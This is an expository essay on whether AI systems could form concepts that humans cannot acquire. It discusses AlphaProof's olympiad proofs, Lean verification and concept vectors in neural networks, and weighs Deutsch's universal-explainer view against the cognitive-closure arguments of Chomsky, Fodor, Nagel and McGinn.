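# Could AI form concepts that humans cannot acquire? Mathematics, physics and philosophy

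## What it means to lack a concept

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now prove theorems and design physics experiments that no person had thought of. Philosophers and mathematicians disagree about whether such work could rest on concepts that people cannot acquire, even from a patient explanation. Some hold that people can grasp anything that anyone can explain. Others think that certain concepts are beyond human minds, or that learning them would take more time or effort than anyone has. Still others think that machines and people will end up with the same concepts anyway. The dispute began before these systems existed, but it now includes arguments about the machine proofs of 2026.

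### Having a concept and reciting its definition

Here, a concept is a reusable unit of thought that groups cases together and supports inferences about them. "Prime", "group" and "energy" are examples. Someone who has the concept of a prime number can work out whether a number they have never seen is prime. For example, 91 is not, because it is 7 × 13. They can also infer that a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. This doesn't hold for 6, which divides 4 × 9 but neither 4 nor 9. And they will use primes in problems that don't mention them, such as whether the square root of 2 is a fraction. A pupil who can recite "divisible only by one and itself" may be unable to do any of this.

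Experts, by contrast, often understand a concept without being able to recite its definition. In *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines*, the number theorist Venkatesh (2025) admits that he does not really know the axioms of a group, one of the basic objects of his subject. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, like the rotations of a cube. When he has to teach the definition, he imagines examples and counterexamples and writes down properties until they clearly separate the two. He and his co-authors worked out much of the theory of objects called hyperspherical varieties before they had the five axioms that now define them. They worked from a stock of examples, some operations for making new ones, and a list of properties that any example ought to have. They wrote the axioms for readers who did not share that background.

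Venkatesh deliberately leaves the meaning of "concept" vague. In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, the mathematician Asvin G. (2026) defines it more specifically as anything that reshapes the search for a solution. A concept may only change which moves a person tries first, as when a chess player senses that a position looks dangerous, or it may add new moves. This definition is broader than the one above, since a hunch could qualify, but it rightly tests for a concept by what a person can do with it rather than by what they can repeat.

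### New, costly and closed concepts

A *new* concept is one that no person has yet, but that people could learn with ordinary study. The number of bridges at a landmass was once such a concept. The city of Königsberg had seven bridges joining four landmasses, and people had tried and failed to find a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler noticed that a walker who enters a landmass must also leave it, so every landmass except the first and last on the walk needs an even number of bridges. In Königsberg all four had an odd number, so no such walk was possible. Mathematicians now call the number of bridges at a landmass the degree of a vertex, and a student can learn to use it in an afternoon.

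A *costly* concept is one that people could learn in principle, but only with more time or memory than a person has. Venkatesh pictures mathematical concepts as a tree in which people define the lower ones using the higher ones. If a concept had ten thousand others above it, and a good student could learn each of those in a week, learning them all would take about 190 years.

A *closed* concept is one that no human mind could acquire, however much time and help it had. There are only proposed examples of closed concepts. The best known comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn, who suggested that some property of the brain explains consciousness and that human minds cannot form the concept of that property. Nobody can show that closed concepts exist by explaining one, because a successful explanation would show that the concept was not closed.

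### Four things that look alike from outside

People who fail to solve a problem or follow a solution may lack a concept, but more often they fail for another reason.

Four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two regions with a common border match. This claim went unproved for nearly a century, although even a child has the concepts needed to understand it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that used 1,200 hours of computing time. An essay in Boston Review recounts the objections, among them that no one can personally understand an argument when part of it is hidden in a box. The proof's length was a real obstacle, but mathematicians understood the kind of cases that the computer worked through, since they had written the program.

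An unfamiliar definition can look far more alien than either. Here is a complete definition of a group in a single axiom:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

The equation holds in any group because z cancels with its inverse, then y, then x, leaving only u. More surprisingly, this one equation implies everything else that is true of groups. William McCune proved this with a theorem-proving program called OTTER. The proof is about thirty lines long, and Venkatesh reproduces part of it and challenges the reader to follow it. Venkatesh says he could never use the definition in his course, although undergraduates learn the concept it defines every year.

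A puzzle that Asvin G. discusses illustrates a missing concept. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the question is whether dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. Someone who thinks only in terms of placing dominoes can fail indefinitely, because each failure rules out only one arrangement. With the usual chessboard colouring, every domino covers one square of each colour, but the missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, and no covering exists. The solver needed a way of grouping the squares that the language of placements did not provide.

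### What a Lean proof guarantees

A formal proof is a proof written so that a computer can check every step. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language and proof checker. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A user or a machine starts with a list of hypotheses and goals and applies tactics, small programs that change the list one step at a time. The tactics build a data structure called the proof term, which encodes the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion. A core program called the kernel then checks the term. If the term passes, the conclusion follows from the axioms, regardless of who found the proof or how.

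The guarantee covers the statement as written in Lean, which may not be the statement people had in mind. Hubert and colleagues built AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for Lean proofs, and trained it on some 80 million Lean problems that a language model had translated from about a million in ordinary language. Unfaithful translations did not matter for training, since a wrong translation is still a problem to practise on, but they matter a great deal when people want to rely on the result. People translated the problems by hand for AlphaProof's attempt at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

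The check also doesn't guarantee that anyone sees why the theorem is true. Proof checkers establish validity, but on their own, according to the essay in Boston Review, "they do not make us wiser." For example, one of AlphaProof's proofs, printed in Hubert and colleagues' supplement, shows that among any five points on a sphere, some four lie in one closed hemisphere. A person can prove this in two sentences by drawing a great circle through two of the points. At least two of the other three must lie in one of the closed hemispheres bounded by that circle, and that hemisphere also contains the first two. AlphaProof's version fills most of a page with determinants and case splits, and few readers would get through it unaided. But it uses the same idea. It represents the great circle by a vector perpendicular to two of the points, and the case splits cover which side of the circle the other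 three are on. So an unreadable proof can contain an ordinary idea, and unreadability alone is poor evidence of a concept that people lack.

### How a network can hold a concept

Researchers look for a neural network's concepts in its activations, the long list of numbers that each layer computes from its input. A list of a thousand numbers marks a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and a concept vector is a direction in that space that corresponds to one concept. The simplest way to find one is to take two sets of inputs, such as chess positions in which the king is in check and positions in which it is not, average the activations over each set, and subtract the second average from the first. Call the difference v. To test a new position with activations h, researchers multiply the matching entries of h and v and add up the results; a high total means that the concept probably applies.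 If the test works, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. Researchers therefore also add some of v to the activations in mid-computation and check whether the output changes in the way they would expect from the concept. This method starts with a label that people already have. To look for a concept that people do not have, researchers must find the direction first and then work out what the high-scoring inputs have in common.

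### One problem, two routes

Problem 2 of the 2024 olympiad is to find all positive integers a and b for which gcd(a^n + b, b^n + a), the greatest common divisor of the two numbers, is the same for all large n. The only such pair is a = b = 1, for which both numbers are always 2. Venkatesh, who thinks machines may lead mathematicians to rewrite much of their conceptual language, compares his own proof of this with AlphaProof's.

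Both ways use modular arithmetic. Working modulo m means keeping only the remainder after dividing by m, as on a 12-hour clock. The notation x ≡ y means that x and y leave the same remainder.

Venkatesh's training disposes him to work modulo one prime p at a time. If a^n ≡ −b and b^n ≡ −a modulo p, then p divides the gcd. So if the gcd is eventually constant, these two equations must hold for all large n or for none. Modulo a prime, every nonzero remainder is a power of one well-chosen number, so remainders have logarithms. Write α, β and c for the logarithms of a, b and −1. The equations become nα = β + c and nβ = α + c. Multiplying the first by β and the second by α makes the left sides equal, so β² + cβ = α² + cα. The quadratic x² + cx therefore takes the same value at α and at β, and by the symmetry of its graph this happens whenever α + β = −c. In the original numbers, this condition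 is ab ≡ −1, so the primes to examine are those that divide ab + 1.

Let p be a prime factor of ab + 1. Then p cannot divide a or b, so a^(p−1) ≡ 1 (mod p) by Fermat's little theorem. If n is one less than a multiple of p − 1, then a^n is congruent to the inverse of a, which is −b because ab ≡ −1. Hence p divides a^n + b and, by the same argument, b^n + a. This happens for arbitrarily large n, so if the gcd of these two numbers is eventually constant, p divides it for every large n. Now let n be a large multiple of p − 1. Then a^n and b^n are both congruent to 1, so 1 + b ≡ 0 and 1 + a ≡ 0, which gives ab + 1 ≡ 2. Since p divides ab + 1, it also divides 2. Therefore 2 is the only prime factor of ab + 1, which must be a power of 2.

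It remains to rule out ab + 1 being 4 or more. In that case it would be a multiple of 4, so one of a and b would leave remainder 1 on division by 4 and the other remainder 3. Then 4 would divide both numbers in the problem when n is odd but only one of them when n is even, so the gcd would never become constant. Therefore ab + 1 = 2, which gives a = b = 1.

According to Venkatesh, AlphaProof went directly to arithmetic modulo ab + 1, whether or not that number is prime. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Problems with Solutions* (2024) gives a similar proof. Let K = ab + 1. K shares no factor greater than 1 with a or b, since such a factor would have to divide 1. Euler's theorem, which extends Fermat's little theorem to any modulus, then gives a number φ(K) for which a^φ(K) ≡ 1 and b^φ(K) ≡ 1 modulo K.

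Take n to be one less than a large multiple of φ(K). Then

a(a^n + b) = a^(n+1) + ab ≡ 1 + ab = K ≡ 0 (mod K),

and because a shares no factor with K, K divides a^n + b. It likewise divides b^n + a. So K divides the gcd, and if the gcd settles, K divides it for all large n. Next take n to be a large multiple of φ(K) itself. Now a^n + b ≡ 1 + b, so ab + 1 divides b + 1. A positive number cannot have a divisor larger than itself, so ab ≤ b, and a = 1. By the same step with the letters exchanged, b = 1.

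When a = 2 and b = 3, the gcd of 2ⁿ + 3 and 3ⁿ + 2 never settles on one value. Here K = 7 and φ(K) = 6. At n = 5 the two numbers are 35 and 245, both multiples of 7. At n = 6 they are 67 and 731, and neither is a multiple of 7. This pattern of divisibility by 7 repeats every six steps, so the gcd keeps changing.

A number theorist can move between the two routes with little trouble. Arithmetic modulo a product of different primes amounts to arithmetic modulo each of them at the same time, so the second route does in one step what Venkatesh does prime by prime. The routes differ slightly when a prime divides ab + 1 more than once. If ab + 1 is 8, for example, its only prime factor is 2, and 8 and 2 are equal modulo 2, so Venkatesh's route needs the extra step modulo 4 that the second route doesn't need.

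Working modulo a prime still feels quite different from working modulo a composite number. Modulo a prime, one can divide by anything except zero and take logarithms, so most of school algebra carries over, and the same trick works for many problems. Modulo a composite number, division can fail. For example, 2 × 1 and 2 × 4 are equal modulo 6, but 1 and 4 are not, so one cannot cancel the 2. Venkatesh reports "a certain amount of mental stress" when he works with composite moduli. In his first version of the argument, he made an invalid division modulo p − 1, which is not a prime, and he noticed only when he wrote the essay. He concludes that prime moduli stand out to mathematicians partly because they suit human memory and habits, and that a machine with other limits need not favour them.

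That seems right, but the example is a mild one. Venkatesh asks "Who knows why?" of AlphaProof's choice of ab + 1, though people have an explanation. Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, suggests pretending that n = −1, so that the two numbers become (ab + 1)/a and (ab + 1)/b, which visibly share the factor ab + 1. The same idea had solved an olympiad problem in 2005. Chen adds that in July 2024 nobody seemed to know a solution that avoided ab + 1 or its prime factors.

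AlphaProof's proof was odd in its structure. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, an online discussion that Wieser (2024) opened for Lean users, Floris van Doorn pointed out that the proof begins with an induction on the number 12 and proves everything difficult in the first case, so that the remaining step is trivial. Every line is valid, but no person would write it. The concepts it needs are remainders, common factors and Euler's theorem, all of which belong to a first course in number theory.

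## The view that people can grasp anything that can be explained

AlphaProof's olympiad proof looked strange, but people could explain it with concepts they already had. The most optimistic view in this dispute is that people could do the same with any result that has an explanation, whoever or whatever found it. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argued for this view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011).

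Deutsch was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. An online discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, reproduces the reply. If Rees means only that human brains are too slow or hold too little, Deutsch answers that people can use computers, as they have long used pencil and paper. Rees may instead mean that another kind of mind could understand things that people could not understand even with unlimited speed and memory. Deutsch thinks this amounts to saying that the world is not explicable, and he finds it no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

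### From universal computers to universal explainers

The first half of the argument rests on a result about computers. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. He showed that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape carries a description of that other machine. Phones and supercomputers are both universal in this sense, so each can run any program the other can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper is universal too, since they can follow a program's instructions one by one.

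In *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview from January 2022, Patel asked Deutsch why he expects AI to be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch first said that brains can run any program, so their only hardware limits are speed and memory. He said people could add to both with whatever technology makes another mind faster. Even if an alien brain had special tissue for a kind of insight that people lack, he argued, that tissue would affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device could do the same job by working out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust, and a person could have one too.

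This shows at most that a brain can run any program. Deutsch also needs the premise that human software makes people "universal explainers", able to create any explanation that any mind could create. That premise doesn't follow from the hardware being universal. Deutsch told Patel that even an ape's brain could probably hold a human mind, if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. If that is right, chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory because of their software, and human software might also prevent people from understanding some things.

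Deutsch's main support for the second premise is that its denial is a bad explanation. Anyone can say that an unsolved problem is beyond human minds, but saying so explains nothing. Deutsch asks for a reason why solving it is impossible. Mathematicians can sometimes give one, as when Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Even then, Deutsch argues, a limit on calculation need not be a limit on understanding. If the laws of physics contained a function that no program could evaluate, physicists would write f(x) for it and study its properties. Students already learn about such a function from Turing's example, which equals 1 if a program stops and 0 if it runs for ever, and they prove theorems about it although no method gives all its values.

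This is a good answer to anyone who declares something a mystery and tells others to stop investigating it. It is weaker against Rees, who claims only that some things may be beyond people. He would also deny that what people cannot explain is inexplicable, because in his scenario the extraterrestrials explain it. A Scientific American column, *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, calls Rees's view more "scientific" than Deutsch's.

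Deutsch conceded in the interview that no experiment could refute his theory. Patel had pressed him with a literacy survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do such tasks as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said that these adults could learn quantum computing, apart from people with serious brain defects. He compared the others to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. They might also have to learn much of the culture that surrounds physics. These explanations may be true of many people. But if Deutsch can attribute almost any failure to learn to motivation or preparation, such failures can hardly count against universality, and successes are weaker evidence for it.

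### Following a program without understanding it

Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000,000, one at a time. A clerk who can add could do the same by hand, which would take about 32 years at one addition a second with no breaks. The clerk would have the right total, 500,000,000,500,000,000, but might have no idea why it came out as it did.

The main objection to Deutsch's argument is that running a program doesn't amount to understanding what it computes. One comment in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* uses the example of the Ackermann function, whose values quickly become too large to write out. With an infinite notebook and infinite time, the commenter could probably compute one of these values but still could not explain the result. Another comment recalls John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese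 by following written instructions, without understanding any Chinese. The same comment adds that a child in kindergarten could learn to carry out each symbol manipulation in a piece of advanced physics, but would not know what any of them was for and could not work out a forgotten one again.

Neural networks widen the gap. If a network has 100 billion weights and multiplies by each of them once per word, a person doing one multiplication a second would need more than 3,000 years to produce one word, and would then know very little about why the network produced it.

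A defender can reply that a short explanation can replace a long calculation. Finding the clerk's total, for example, doesn't require a billion additions. If 1 is paired with 1,000,000,000, 2 with 999,999,999, and so on, each of the 500 million pairs adds up to 1,000,000,001, so one multiplication gives the answer. Someone who understands this can also add the first hundred numbers or the first trillion, while the clerk would have to start again. Deutsch's remark about f(x) goes further, since physicists could understand that function without any hope of running it.

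The reply works for this example, but it weakens the first half of Deutsch's argument. If people understand a computation by finding the pattern in it, their ability to carry out every step is no longer a reason to think that they can understand everything. They must also be able to find or learn the pattern, and Rees doubted that they always can.

Most long outputs have no pattern. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 zeros and ones, but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ strings of under 990 digits that could describe them. So fewer than one in a thousand of the 1,000-digit strings has a description more than ten digits shorter than itself. Deutsch can accept this, because no mind could explain a string without a pattern, and his claim covers only what someone could explain.

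Explanations that exist but run to millions of pages are a harder case for Deutsch. He would count them as problems of memory and speed, which people can solve by adding hardware. The commenter with the kindergarten example partly agrees, saying that if engineers slowly joined new hardware to the commenter's brain, the resulting person might come to understand anything, but could not explain it to the commenter of today. Deutsch's claim is much less comforting if "people" includes people with rebuilt brains, because the dispute over AI is largely about what people could learn from an explanation with the brains they have.

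### Minds with notation, instruments and colleagues

A more modest defence looks at how people with ordinary brains have learned difficult science. The philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry developed it against Colin McGinn, Jerry Fodor and others who infer from the limits of the brain that some truths must be out of reach. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) distinguishes whether a theory is true from whether people find it intuitive. Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy made sense to those who learned it, but it was false. Quantum mechanics gives accurate predictions, but it describes a particle as being in two places at once, and perhaps nobody will ever find that natural. The fact that a subject baffles people is therefore poor evidence that they cannot reach a true theory of it.

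*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) gives the example of the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians may be unable to picture one, but they can easily count its parts. Each corner has four coordinates, each either 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 corners. Four edges leave each corner, one for each coordinate that can change, and every edge joins two corners, so there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. With three coordinates, the same method gives 8 corners and 12 edges, which anyone can check on a box. A person who can reason like this has the concept of a tesseract, even if they can't picture one.

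Boudry and colleagues object more broadly that pessimists consider a single brain without tools. The naked eye cannot see ultraviolet light, but nobody concludes that science cannot study it. Unaided brains could not model the climate either, yet scientists do it with mathematics and computers. Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists who visited the earth 40,000 years ago, saw that human brains had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and reported that humans would never understand curved space-time. The report would have been wrong, even though human biology has changed little since. The paper compares other animals to adding machines, which have fixed abilities, and humans to universal computers, which can keep extending theirs. This analogy does not prove the view, and it leaves open which extensions would lead to understanding.

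The clerk's problem arises again when tools do most of the work. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but Boudry and colleagues say that the scientific community does. They borrow Daniel Dennett's idea that it is mere prejudice to locate understanding only in individuals. That is reasonable for many purposes, since a laboratory can rely on results that no single member could reproduce. But if a thousand people each check one part of an argument and none of them can use the idea that connects the parts, it would be odd to say that people have acquired that idea.

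The paper has better evidence in its account of how physicists learn quantum mechanics. Beginners have to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results. Experts often know what sort of answer to expect before a detailed calculation, and notice when an answer feels wrong. Part of the change comes from linking the new theory to things they already know. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, for example, limits how sharply a particle can have both a position and a momentum:

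Δx · Δp ≥ ħ/2

Here Δx and Δp are the spreads in position and momentum, and ħ is a constant of nature. Most of the principle holds for any wave. Confining a wave to a small region requires combining many different wavelengths. If k is 2π divided by the wavelength, the spreads in x and k obey Δx · Δk ≥ ½, for sound as much as for electrons. For a student who understands waves, the only strange fact left to accept is the relation p = ħk, which comes from quantum mechanics. Multiplying the inequality for waves by ħ then gives Heisenberg's principle.

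So people can acquire concepts that evolution did nothing to prepare them for. But all of these examples are theories that people invented. Any concepts that people cannot acquire would be missing from the history of science, which would still look like an unbroken series of successes. The 40,000-year story has the same weakness, since the extraterrestrials could have been wrong about space-time but right about another concept that no one has noticed is missing.

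Boudry and colleagues think that if science has a limit, it will be more like a swamp than a wall, with each step taking more effort than the last. They allow that some theories may eventually be beyond anyone's grasp. Vlerick and Boudry likewise say they have refuted McGinn's argument for closure but have not shown that nothing is closed. The 2020 paper asks pessimists to demonstrate that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would bring people closer to solving a given mystery. Hardly anyone could demonstrate that. The demand is a fair reply to someone who claims that a problem will never be solved, but it gives little reason to believe that every problem will be.

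### Languages that nobody could translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) asks what would justify saying that another mind has wholly alien concepts. He considers the popular idea that different cultures or periods organise experience through different systems of concepts, or "schemes". He ties schemes to languages, so that two languages express the same scheme if speakers can translate them into each other. A completely alien scheme would then belong to a language that people could not translate to any significant extent.

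Davidson argues that nobody could have grounds for calling something a language if people could not translate it. To treat noises as speech, a listener must credit the speaker with detailed beliefs and intentions, and it is hard to see how to do that without translating what the speaker says. A go-between would not help. If people can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and a Saturnian claims to translate Plutonian, they know that this is the claim only if they have translated the Saturnian's words correctly. If what the Saturnian seems to be saying stops making sense, they have reason to doubt their own translation.

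Davidson considers whether we could recognise an alien scheme by what it does. Some philosophers say that a scheme organises the world. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, and to say that aliens arrange things differently, we have to pick out the same things they do, which already requires some translation. Others say that a scheme fits experience. Davidson replies that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien scheme would be largely true but untranslatable. He then turns to the logician Alfred Tarski's test for a theory of truth, which requires the theory to yield, for every sentence of a language, a statement such as "*Schnee ist weiss* is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of that statement translates the German sentence, so we cannot apply the test to a language we cannot translate.

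On Davidson's argument, no one could justifiably claim that a mind has concepts if people could translate none of them. The argument does allow for smaller gaps. A language may have a word with no equivalent expression in another language, and people can identify the gap because they understand most of what surrounds it. Even then, Davidson thinks it may be unclear whether the speakers differ in their concepts or in their beliefs. If a friend looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl, she may have misjudged the boat or she may use the word differently. Interpreters have to assume that other speakers are right about most things before they can decide which. Davidson does not conclude that all speakers share a single conceptual scheme, because he thinks that claim makes no sense if it makes no sense to say that their schemes differ.

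Local gaps are the more likely kind with AI, because a system that writes English and Lean already shares a great deal with its readers. Suppose that such a system also sorted whole numbers into two kinds and used the sorting to find correct proofs, but nobody could work out the rule. People would have good grounds to suspect that they lacked a concept, and nothing in Davidson's argument implies that they could learn it. If the system defined the two kinds in Lean, people would at least have a translation, though perhaps a hopelessly long one, because every Lean definition unpacks into terms that they already have. They would have no definition to unpack if the sorting existed only in the network's activations.

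People can sometimes learn a concept that they cannot translate into their own language. In *Esquemas y rudimentos*, Hernández Iglesias argues that Davidson's principle, which denies that two languages could be mutually untranslatable, conflicts with accounts of how people learn languages and how languages evolve. He wants to repair Davidson's case rather than defend alien conceptual schemes, but his point also supports the view that people can grasp anything that can be explained. Speakers of a language with no number words beyond "many" could not translate "prime", but they could learn to count and multiply, and then learn what a prime is.

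### Deutsch's argument and AI

Deutsch has applied his argument to AI. In the 2011 book he guessed that every AI would be a person and a general-purpose explainer. He told Patel that such a system could have the same kinds of thought as people and no others, and he rejected the suggestion that it might be as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. It could certainly think faster, but he thinks people could catch up by using the same technology, and his claim is about which explanations it could reach.

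He does not extend this to programs with narrow goals. In the interview he accepted that a neural network could work out how to win at chess, but said that only a general intelligence could have thought of the smartphone. *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, in The Decoder, reports his answer to a test of general intelligence that OpenAI's Sam Altman had proposed. Deutsch said that human thinking consists mainly of choosing motivations, and that we recognise people as general intelligences by telling their story. A forum post, *Why I No Longer Find Rationalist AI Safety Arguments*, credits Deutsch with persuading its author, who had considered AI the greatest threat to humanity for about a decade, that the usual case for this view rests on a mistaken philosophy of knowledge and personhood.

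The other two arguments have less to do with machine minds. Boudry and colleagues treat computers as tools that extend human thought and as a model for how it can grow. The only non-human speakers Davidson mentions are imaginary ones from Saturn and Pluto.

On Deutsch's view, if the systems that found the machine proofs are universal explainers, their concepts are within human reach. If the systems are not universal explainers, they may have found useful patterns without having explanations, much as a chess program can find a strong move. People would then have to work out the explanations themselves. Deutsch would expect them to succeed wherever an explanation exists, but his argument does not imply how long that would take.

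## The view that some concepts are closed to human minds

Deutsch asks anyone who says a problem is beyond human minds to explain why people could never solve it. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosophers Jerry Fodor, Thomas Nagel and Colin McGinn had given general reasons long before he wrote. They argued that human minds evolved with a particular structure, and that it would be surprising if that structure were suited to understanding every truth about the world.

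### Problems, mysteries and bounded minds

Chomsky uses language as his model for the limits of the human mind. Children easily learn whichever language they hear around them, and he credits this to a language faculty with definite properties. In a passage that Demircioglu quotes in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (2016), he writes that the same properties that allow this learning also make other possible languages unlearnable.

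Chomsky expects the same of the abilities people use in science. In *Reflections on Language* (1975) he distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are systematically beyond them. He often gives the example of rats, which can learn complicated mazes but will never learn to turn right at every prime-numbered junction, however long they train, because they cannot form the concept of a prime.

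One of Chomsky's candidates for a mystery that humans cannot solve comes from Descartes. It is our ordinary ability to speak in ways that are endlessly new and suit our circumstances without being caused by them (Chomsky 2014, *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*). *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, a published conversation, raises the possibility that humans will never understand this ability. Chomsky regards it as a truism that human understanding has some limits, but this doesn't show that any particular question is beyond those limits.

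Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, gives the name "epistemic boundedness" to the general thesis that the mind's make-up restricts the kinds of problems people can solve. He thought any psychology would have trouble avoiding this thesis. An object with no internal structure, such as a brick, learns nothing, so a mind that learns must have some structure, and that structure will allow it to entertain some beliefs and not others.

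A single artificial neuron shows how a concept can be closed to a learner. The neuron receives two inputs, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if ax + by is greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Training can change only a, b and t. The neuron can learn the concept "both inputs are 1", for example with a = b = 1 and t = 1.5, but it can never learn "exactly one input is 1". To output 1 when only x is 1, it needs a > t, and to output 1 when only y is 1, it needs b > t, so a + b > 2t. To output 0 when both inputs are 0, it needs t ≥ 0, so 2t ≥ t. Then a + b > t, and the neuron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

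A single neuron with inputs x and y, each 0 or 1, cannot be trained to output 1 only when exactly one input is 1, but adding a second neuron makes this possible. If the second neuron computes z, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, then x + y − 2z is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Fodor's argument makes it plausible that any fixed structure has limits, but it leaves open whether those limits exclude any truths and how easily an addition to the structure could move them. Deutsch would say that a human mind is much more like a computer that can run any program than like a single neuron.

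Some philosophers argue, against Fodor, that people can acquire concepts by relying on experts and instruments. For example, a patient can ask about an enzyme that only the doctor could describe. But a patient who can do nothing more with the word is in much the same position as the pupil who recites the definition of a prime.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel argues that reality does not depend on what anyone can conceive. He considers people who never develop past a nine-year-old's understanding. They can talk and know many things about the world, but they will never understand general relativity. If everyone were like this, relativity would still be true, although nobody could conceive of it. Nagel then imagines beings who are to us as we are to these people. They could truly say that some aspects of the world are beyond us, and this would still be true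 if the beings did not exist.

The story is partly a reply to Davidson, who doubted that anyone could make sense of concepts that people could not translate. We can translate everything the nine-year-olds say, but they can translate only part of what we say. A philosopher among them who used Davidson's argument to conclude that they could express everything would be wrong. A defender of Davidson can answer that the story makes sense to us only because we already have the concepts the nine-year-olds lack. This is a good point about evidence, since the nine-year-olds would have trouble justifying a belief in relativity, but Nagel's claim is about what exists.

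His comparison helps us understand what closed concepts would be, but it doesn't make them likely. Real nine-year-olds grow up, while those in his story are assumed never to. The dispute is about whether adults are at a final stage or could still go further.

### McGinn's argument about consciousness

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, McGinn (1989) names a particular concept that he thinks people cannot have. Under his definition of *cognitive closure*, a type of mind is closed to a property if and only if its procedures for forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property, and closed to a theory if and only if they cannot extend to an understanding of it. According to Vlerick and Boudry, this requires an obstacle that lies in the mind itself, holds in principle and is complete. For example, people cannot observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, but this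 is not cognitive closure, because any other creature in the same place would have the same limit.

McGinn begins by arguing that the brain must have some property P that explains how it produces consciousness, though he has no theory of what P is. He reasons that brains cause conscious states, and unless this is a miracle or a brute fact, something about brains must explain it, just as something about matter explains how life arose from it. People could look for P in their own experience or in the brain, but McGinn argues that neither will lead them to it.

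People can know by introspection that they are in pain, but not how the pain depends on their neurons. McGinn adds that people can form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have. Someone blind from birth cannot form the concept of seeing red, and humans cannot conceive of what bats experience when they find their way by echoes. A complete theory of how experience depends on the brain would also explain the bat's experience. McGinn thinks nobody could understand that part without grasping what the bat's experience is like, so humans cannot understand the complete theory.

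Looking at the brain fails for a different reason. The senses present objects in space, and McGinn cannot imagine any spatial property that would make it clear why a brain is conscious. He thinks scientists form concepts of things they can't see by extending what they can see. They got the concept of a molecule, for instance, by thinking of objects like the ones around them, only much smaller. Smaller versions of what we see in the brain would not explain consciousness either. He also argues that we can't infer P from brain data, because purely physical properties are enough to explain purely physical data.

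McGinn believes that P may nevertheless be quite simple, since consciousness appeared early in evolution, before language, and people understand much about language. He writes that the problem is hard because of its type, not its size. Even descendants with much larger frontal lobes, he argues, would fail to solve it if they formed their concepts of brains and experience as we do, which is why he considers P closed to human minds rather than just very hard to grasp.

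McGinn's argument is weakest where it treats evidence from brain scans and evidence from experience separately. Researchers can ask why a certain pattern of brain activity occurs when someone reports seeing yellow, and a theory of that correlation could introduce a property that neither kind of evidence would suggest alone. McGinn himself denies that understanding a connection requires a single faculty that reveals both of the things connected. He therefore needs a further reason to think that evidence from both faculties could never lead to the right concept.

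*The Brain and its Boundaries* (Dennett 1991) is a review of the book in which McGinn reprinted this argument. Dennett accepts that some things may be beyond human understanding but complains that McGinn hardly looked at the available science. McGinn says the missing concepts belong to a level that is neither experience nor physical hardware but would explain the link between them. Dennett replies that cognitive scientists already work at such a level when they describe the mind as software. McGinn would deny that these descriptions explain consciousness, and he may be right. But then he and Dennett would have to argue about particular theories, which McGinn's argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

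### Why philosophy might be harder than physics

In *Problems in Philosophy* (1993), McGinn extended the diagnosis to free will, the self, meaning and knowledge. He conjectured that human reason works by "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings", or CALM. Vlerick and Boudry explain this as understanding a thing by finding its basic elements and the laws by which they interact. Water, for example, flows because its molecules attract one another weakly enough to slide past each other, and anyone who knows this can see why heating makes it flow more easily. McGinn says that conscious states are not products of brain parts in this way, and that free will and the self do not fit this pattern either.

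McGinn thinks philosophers respond to such problems in four ways. On free will, for example, some say it is only acting on one's own desires, some call it a basic fact that nothing explains, some appeal to something supernatural, and some deny that people have it at all. He thinks the argument continues because humans lack the concepts that would settle it.

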